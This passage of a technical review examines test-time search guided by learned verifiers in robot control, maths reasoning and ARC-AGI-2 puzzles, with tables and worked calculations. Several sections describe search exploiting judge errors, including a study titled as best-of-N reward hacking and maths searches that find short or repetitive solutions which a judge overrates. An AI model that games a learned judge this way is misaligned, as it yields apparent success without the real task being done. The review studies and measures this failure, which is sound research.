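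The tests used deliberately awkward instructions. The unfamiliar tasks also had cluttered scenes, where the robot had to use the instruction to identify the right object. The policy alone succeeded 41.5% of the time on familiar tasks and 29.7% on unfamiliar ones. CoVer added 16 and 31 points respectively. Compared with the further-trained policy, CoVer's advantage was 15 points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones. (The abstract gives 22 and 13, which appears to be the gain from combining CoVer with the further-trained policy.)

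These figures imply that further training alone gained about 19 points on the unfamiliar tasks but only 2.5 on the familiar ones. CoVer did better on both, but its advantage over the trained policy was no larger on the unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also doesn't test verification alone, because CoVer had reworded instructions to choose from and used frozen image and text encoders trained on web data. Using one random rewording without a verifier made little difference, with 42.3% on familiar tasks and 28.7% on unfamiliar ones, so the choice among rewordings was important.

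A verifier can also score actions poorly when instructions are unfamiliar. In the same tests, RoboMonkey failed to select the best actions, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to the difference between the tests and its training data. With a stronger policy on another benchmark, CoVer raised average success from 3.8% to 13.1%, but success in the block-stacking task rose only from zero to 0.7%. To measure separately how well the verifier and the policy generalise, researchers could take pairs of actions in the same unfamiliar states and record how often the verifier gives the better action a higher score and how often the policy gives it a higher probability.

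### When more proposals make the choice worse

With a perfect verifier, more proposals can only help. The RoboMonkey study simulated such a verifier by always picking the candidate closest to the demonstrator's action. With 10,000 candidates, OpenVLA's error fell by 59%, or about a fifth for each tenfold increase. About 100 random actions were enough to include one closer to the demonstration than OpenVLA's usual choice. But V-GPS never succeeded with random proposals, so this result is weak evidence about learned verifiers.

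Nakamoto and colleagues varied the number of proposals in simulation, using value functions trained with IQL and with Cal-QL. The table gives success rates.

| Actions ranked | Eggplant, IQL | Eggplant, Cal-QL | Drink can, IQL | Drink can, Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 49% | 49% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 30% | 38% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% | 37% | 38% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% | 31% | 38% |
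| 100 | 35% | 63% | 37% | 36% |

In the eggplant task, success with IQL peaked at 10 proposals, and at 30 it was lower than with the policy alone. Success with Cal-QL, which penalises untried actions, rose up to 50 proposals and then dropped sharply. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute IQL's decline to exploitation of the value function. This is the same overestimation that taking the maximum over value estimates caused in Atari. Success at picking up a drink can did not decline in this way, so the best number of proposals depends on the task as well as the value function.

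A simple calculation produces the same rise and fall. Suppose each proposal has a probability g of being good and a probability t of being a bad action that the value function overrates. The overrated actions score highest, the good ones next and the remaining bad ones lowest. Ranking N proposals then succeeds if at least one is good and none is overrated, which has probability

(1 − t)^N − (1 − t − g)^N.

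| Proposals (N) | Success, 1% overrated | Success, 0.1% overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 81% | 88% |
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 50 | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Here g is 20%. The first few proposals mainly raise the chance of finding a good action, and later ones mostly raise the chance of finding an overrated one. If t is larger in unfamiliar states, a proposal count that worked well in familiar states may be too high there.

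Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found such a turning point with a verifier trained on 500 comparisons. With 16 or more proposals, ranking did worse than carrying out a single noisy action. They also prove a bound on the worst case. The true advantage of the top-ranked proposal over an average one is at least

(top score − average score) − σ√(N − 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's errors across the proposals. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and σ is 0.5, the bound is about 0.04 for 10 proposals and −1.25 for 50. The top score rises slowly with N, while the largest error that could sit on a single proposal grows with √N.

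Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of verifier errors by adding them on purpose. Their verifier simulated each candidate for five control steps and scored progress and safety. They made it inaccurate by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects, or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They did not change the policy, π₀.₅, or the environment it acted in.

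Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 raised the rate of safe success from 43.8% to 49.8% with an accurate verifier, and to 47.0% on average with inaccurate verifiers. Ranking still helped overall, but some tasks got much worse. With noisy positions, the robot succeeded at handing over a drink in five of ten trials with 5 proposals, but in only one of ten with 75. This task was chosen because it showed the problem clearly.

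Khattar and colleagues found more evidence when they considered only candidates that the noisy verifier predicted to be safe. Using the same saved states, they found 95 unsafe choices with 5 proposals and 161 with 75. A safety filter based on the verifier's own predictions cannot remove these choices, because the verifier predicts that they are safe.

Choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, reduced the harm in some conditions. With 75 proposals and a simulated arm that responded too weakly, it raised the rate of safe success from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered the rate of safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With noisy positions, safe success rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single degree of randomness was best for every type of error.

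## Language models that search with a learned judge

A language model working on a maths problem can write many solutions, or many versions of the next step, and a second network, the learned judge, can choose among them. Robots that rank proposed actions work in much the same way, but a language model can also look further ahead because the next state is always the text so far plus the new step. Like other learned value functions, the judge can fail on unfamiliar problems.

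### Partial solutions as states

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, set out how mathematical reasoning fits the usual description of search. A state s is the problem together with the steps written so far. An action a is one more step, and the next state, s ⊕ a, is the old text with that step added. The language model is the policy. The reward r is 1 for a finished, correct solution and 0 for everything else, so the true value of an unfinished solution is

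v(s) = max v(s ⊕ a),

where the maximum runs over all possible next steps. The value is 1 if some continuation leads to a correct solution and 0 if none does. The judge estimates the probability that it is 1.

An outcome reward model scores only finished solutions, while a process reward model scores every step. Researchers can pay people to label the steps, or they can let a language model continue from each step many times and record how often it reaches the known answer. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.25. This label depends on the model that wrote the continuations, so a correct step gets a low label if that model rarely finishes the solution from there.

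When a language model finishes a solution, it usually has only the judge's score, whereas a chess program gets the actual result at the end of a game. The intermediate steps earn no reward either, so predicting the next state exactly does not correct the judge's errors.

### From choosing whole answers to searching a tree

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n complete solutions independently, the judge scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. In a weighted version, the program adds the scores of solutions that give the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Majority voting returns the most common answer and needs no judge.

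Beam search uses the judge before the solutions are complete. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the version in Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, works as follows.

1. The language model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The judge scores them, and the program keeps the best four.
3. The language model writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
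4. The program repeats the scoring and continuing until the solutions end or it reaches 40 rounds. It then chooses among the finished solutions by weighted best-of-n.

Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, in which the language model writes up to k steps beyond the one being scored. The judge's score for the resulting text becomes the score of the original step.

Tree search can return to partial solutions that it set aside. Monte Carlo tree search works much as it does in board games, but the language model completes the solution from each new step and the judge scores the result. Since the number of possible next steps is practically unlimited, the tree contains only steps that the language model sampled.

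### How accurate the judge has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these methods depend on the judge. The language model CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries, and short Python programs to solve school maths problems. The researchers tested three methods: choosing among five complete programs, building programs piece by piece with a tree search, and repeatedly correcting a complete program.

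Chen and colleagues first simulated judges of different accuracy by using the correct answers to score each program and inverting some scores at random. At 80% accuracy or below, tree search did worse than the other methods. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and it began to beat them. They concluded that tree search and repeated correction need a judge with at least 90% accuracy to improve much on choosing among complete programs.

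The next experiments used real language models as judges. In the table, accuracy is how often the judge scored a correct program above a wrong one. The last two columns give the share of correct queries on Spider, a set of database questions.

| Judge | Accuracy | Best of five | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5, with results of running the query | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
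| CodeLlama-13B trained as a judge, with the same results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect simulated judge | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Without a judge, the language model's most likely query was correct 62.3% of the time, so the weaker judges lowered accuracy. Running the queries helped a great deal, partly because the program could reject any that failed to run. This check is exact, but it tests only one necessary condition, since a query that runs can still return the wrong data.

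GPT-3.5 reached the 90% threshold, but tree search still gained nothing over choosing among complete queries. The simulation may have overstated the benefit of search because its errors were random. A real judge tends to repeat the same mistake, and a search keeps generating programs that were not in the set used to measure the judge's accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that tree search would commit to an incorrect partial program with a high score and hardly explore the alternatives. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other two methods.

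These models are now old, and today's judges may be much more accurate. The comparison still shows that search can perform worse than a simpler method that uses the same judge.

### When more search exploits the judge's errors

Snell and colleagues compared best-of-n and beam search on MATH, a set of high-school competition questions, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Both methods got the same number of samples, up to 256 per problem. Beam search was clearly better with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number grew, and it often fell below best-of-n. Lookahead search, which was meant to make the scores more accurate, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

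The researchers attribute the decline to the search exploiting the judge's errors. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. The judge scored these solutions highly, and a stronger search was better at finding them.

The effect depended on difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the language model solved each problem in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest of five levels, more beam search lowered accuracy. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, since the language model rarely found the right answer on its own and the judge could guide it. On the hardest level, no method made much progress. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter of the computation.

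The judge's training data also mattered. Snell and colleagues first trained a judge on a public set of human-labelled solutions written by GPT-4. Even best-of-n could exploit this judge, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differed from GPT-4's. The researchers replaced it with one trained on PaLM 2's own continuations. A judge can therefore face unfamiliar states on the same problems if a different model writes the solutions.

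*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best search method depends on the language model, the judge and the difficulty of the problem. With the method chosen to suit them, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. A judge can therefore be very useful, at least on a widely used type of problem.

### Problems harder than those in training

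Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search on difficulty levels missing from training. They trained the language model and the judge on four of MATH's five levels, leaving out level 4 in one test and level 5 in another, and then tested each pair on the missing level.

The table shows how many percentage points of coverage beam search gained or lost relative to independent samples. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The value judge estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, and the process judge estimates whether each step is correct.

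| Judge and number of finished solutions | Level 4, in training | Level 4, left out | Level 5, in training | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value judge, 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value judge, 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process judge, 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process judge, 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search helped with one finished solution, even on levels left out of training, but with 32 solutions it did far worse than independent sampling. Leaving a level out of training usually widened this gap slightly, but most of the gap was there even when the level had been included.

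The comparison gives both methods the same number of finished solutions but not the same amount of computation. Beam search generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. With equal computation, independent sampling could have drawn roughly eight solutions for each one from beam search. That would reduce or remove the advantage of search in the first and third rows and increase its losses in the other two.

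Varied solutions also improve coverage. In beam search, many finished solutions can share the same early steps, so one bad choice can ruin all of them, while an early mistake in an independent sample ruins only that sample. Yu and colleagues traced most failures to such choices. On the missing levels, 81% to 84% of failed searches with the value judge had generated a step that could still lead to the answer, then discarded every such step.

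In another test, the program chose steps at random, with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ). With τ at 10 and scores between 0 and 1, it was at most 11% more likely to pick the highest-scoring candidate than the lowest, so the choice was almost uniform. When the program could keep eight of 64 candidates, choosing this way instead of by the judge's ranking raised the chance of keeping at least one usable step by about 11 percentage points on both missing levels. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems that the judge had trained for, the gain was only 1.6 points.

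In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, the same three researchers, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), proposed a judge that also estimates its own uncertainty. They reported that it raised the coverage of search on GSM8K from 85.8% to 90.5% with 16 samples. This gain was on familiar problems, so it does not show that the method would recover the losses on the missing levels.

### New types of problem and new writers

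Cinquin and colleagues tested search on 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from Alibaba's Qwen family and the judge made for it. The judge's training problems came from only two of the sets, GSM8K and MATH. The table gives average accuracy over all 23 sets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Best of 8, by the judge's final score | 72.7% |
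| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 solutions correct | 79.8% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did no better than best-of-8, although they generated considerably more text. The learned judge gained 1.3 points over majority voting, while a perfect judge, which would pick a correct solution whenever the eight included one, would have gained 8.4.

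Best-first search did very badly because it has to compare partial solutions from different branches and stops at the first one that reaches an answer. Unlike planners, it had no exact check to reject a wrong solution, and it finished too few solutions for the judge to choose well among them.

The judge's scores were also less reliable early in a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Over roughly the last 30 steps, the correlation was lower on the unfamiliar problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH, but at about 30 steps from the end it was equally poor on both. Tree search relies on these early scores, while best-of-n needs only the last one. The study tested only one pair of language model and judge, so other pairs may do better.

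*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) reports that its search was more accurate than majority voting with the same number of tokens on two sets of maths problems that were not used to train its judge. The improvement reached 30% on AMC23, a set of competition problems harder than those in the judge's training. But AMC23 has only 40 problems. Majority voting also doesn't use a judge, so a comparison with best-of-n using the same judge is needed to show how much of the gain came from the search.

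Judges trained on maths have more trouble with other subjects. *ContextPRM* (2025) attributes this to field-specific training signals and reports better results from a judge trained to assess whether each step follows coherently from the last. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four types of judge in 14 fields. Judges that wrote an assessment of each step did worse than those that wrote an assessment of the outcome. The paper attributes this to errors in automatically generated step labels, which make long solutions hard to judge, especially solutions that correct their own mistakes. Scoring each step, which tree search needs, is therefore not always an advantage outside maths.

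Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, tested how learned judges score solutions from a model other than the one whose text they were trained on. They paired two judges with two language models on 50 MATH problems and randomly switched off parts of each judge's network to see how much its scores varied. The scores varied more on text from a model unlike the one used in training. In one search, a step with a calculation error scored 0.85 and a correct step scored 0.76. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, so it could have served as a warning.

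They also show how such errors add up. If a fraction ε of steps include an unfamiliar candidate, the judge chooses wrongly in a fraction ρ of those cases, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of success by Δ, then the expected loss over T steps is at least T·ε·ρ·Δ. With ε at 10%, ρ at 30% and Δ at 20 percentage points, the expected loss is at least 12 points over 20 steps and 24 points over 40.

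They address this by averaging many scores from randomly altered versions of the judge. They prove that the loss then grows more slowly than the number of steps, and they report better accuracy than other search methods on two maths benchmarks. The proof assumes that the scores are correct on average, so the method cannot correct an error that all the versions share. Taking the minimum over the robots' value networks has the same limitation.

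### Drawing more samples with an imperfect judge

Suppose that 1% of a language model's samples are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct samples and 5% of wrong ones. Among 10,000 samples, 100 are correct and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The share of accepted samples that are correct is therefore

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

Drawing more samples increases both numbers in proportion, so the share stays the same. If the program returns the first sample that the judge accepts, its chance of success levels off at 15%. With an exact check, enough samples make success almost certain.

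| Maximum number of samples | Success with the learned judge | Success with an exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 15.3% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 15.4% | More than 99.9% |

When the exact check accepts no answer, the program can also detect that it has failed. With the learned judge, it will probably return a wrong answer long before it finds a correct one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this distinction between exact checks and imperfect ones, such as language models used as judges or unit tests, which run code on a few examples.

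On unfamiliar problems, the share of accepted samples that are correct can fall below 15% in two ways. If only 0.1% of all samples are correct, the share falls to 1.8%, even though the judge is as accurate as before. If 1% are still correct but the judge accepts 10% of wrong samples, the share falls to 8%. To raise the share to 90% when 1% of all samples are correct, the judge could accept only about one in a thousand wrong samples.

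A better language model does not always solve the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. In the example, if the share of correct samples doubled to 2% but the judge also accepted wrong ones twice as often, still about 15% of accepted samples would be correct.

Using several judges helps if their errors are independent. In the original example, 77% of accepted samples are correct when two judges must both accept a sample, and 98% are correct when three must. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that adding judges can make results worse when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a convincing wrong answer. A majority of three judges then accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven accepts it 75% of the time.

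Voting can also help find the correct answer. Of 1,000 samples, the judge accepts about 9 correct ones, which all give the same answer, and 50 wrong ones. If the wrong samples are spread over many different answers, the correct answer gets the most votes, and weighted best-of-n will probably find it. If 10 or more of the wrong samples agree, their answer wins instead. Drawing more samples therefore helps voting only when the correct answer is more common among accepted samples than the most common wrong answer.

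### Unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, and the test grid often adds something the examples did not show. Many rules that fit the examples fail on the test.

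*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate solutions with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, ten from a picture of it and eleven from programs that the models write. If the first eight largely agree, the system stops. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the candidates and their reasoning, then picks a first choice, which gets two points, and a second choice, which gets one. The system submits the two answers with the most points.

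This is an elaborate form of best-of-n, since the judges see only complete solutions. Land also tried staged methods, such as writing a hint first or identifying the objects before the rule. He found that these made the candidates more alike and lowered performance, but he did not compare them at equal cost.

Land's system scored 72.9% on 120 non-public puzzles, in results the ARC Prize organisation announced in February 2026. The best single model on the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Land's system cost about $39 per puzzle and GPT-5.2 Pro about $16, so the two did not use equal computation.

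Land analysed a separate run on the public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids.

| Outcome | Test grids |
|---|---|
| At least one candidate correct | 144 |
| Solved by the full system | 128 |
| Extra grids solved because of the judges' selection, compared with majority voting | 7 |
| Extra grids solved because judges could combine candidates into a new answer | 1 |

Majority voting would therefore have solved 120 grids, and a perfect choice among the candidates would have solved 144. The judges' selection solved 127, which is 7 more than majority voting out of a possible 24. Most of the system's success came from generating varied candidates, many of which agreed on the right answer.

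The judges sometimes recovered an answer that voting would have missed. In one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, 8 agreed on another, and only one candidate was correct. The examples didn't determine what happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities.

In 17 other cases, the judges passed over a correct candidate. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges discarded the few that dealt with them correctly. The judges were least reliable where the test differed most from the examples, although Land describes this as a pattern in several failures and did not measure it.

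Running the programs that the models write is not an exact check either. A program can reproduce every example pair and still encode the wrong rule, so the examples work like the unit tests above. Land's figures also come from a single run, and he tuned the system on the public puzzles. On the private puzzles, which were new to the system, it scored only about 3 points lower.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Land had expected stronger models to narrow the lead of systems like his, and new models had begun to do so soon after he submitted his. The score shows that a system can now solve most puzzles of this type, but not whether the model proposes better answers, judges them better or considers more of them. A reasoning model may also try and reject several ideas within one long response, and its final score would be the same as if it had got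 the answer right at once.

The score is also uncertain evidence about unfamiliar states. Each hidden puzzle has a new rule, but 1,000 training puzzles in the same format are public, and developers can generate more. By late 2026, the puzzles may have been much more familiar to new models than to the first ones tested. To measure what search contributes, researchers would need to test the same model with and without search, using equal amounts of computation, on puzzles unlike its training data.
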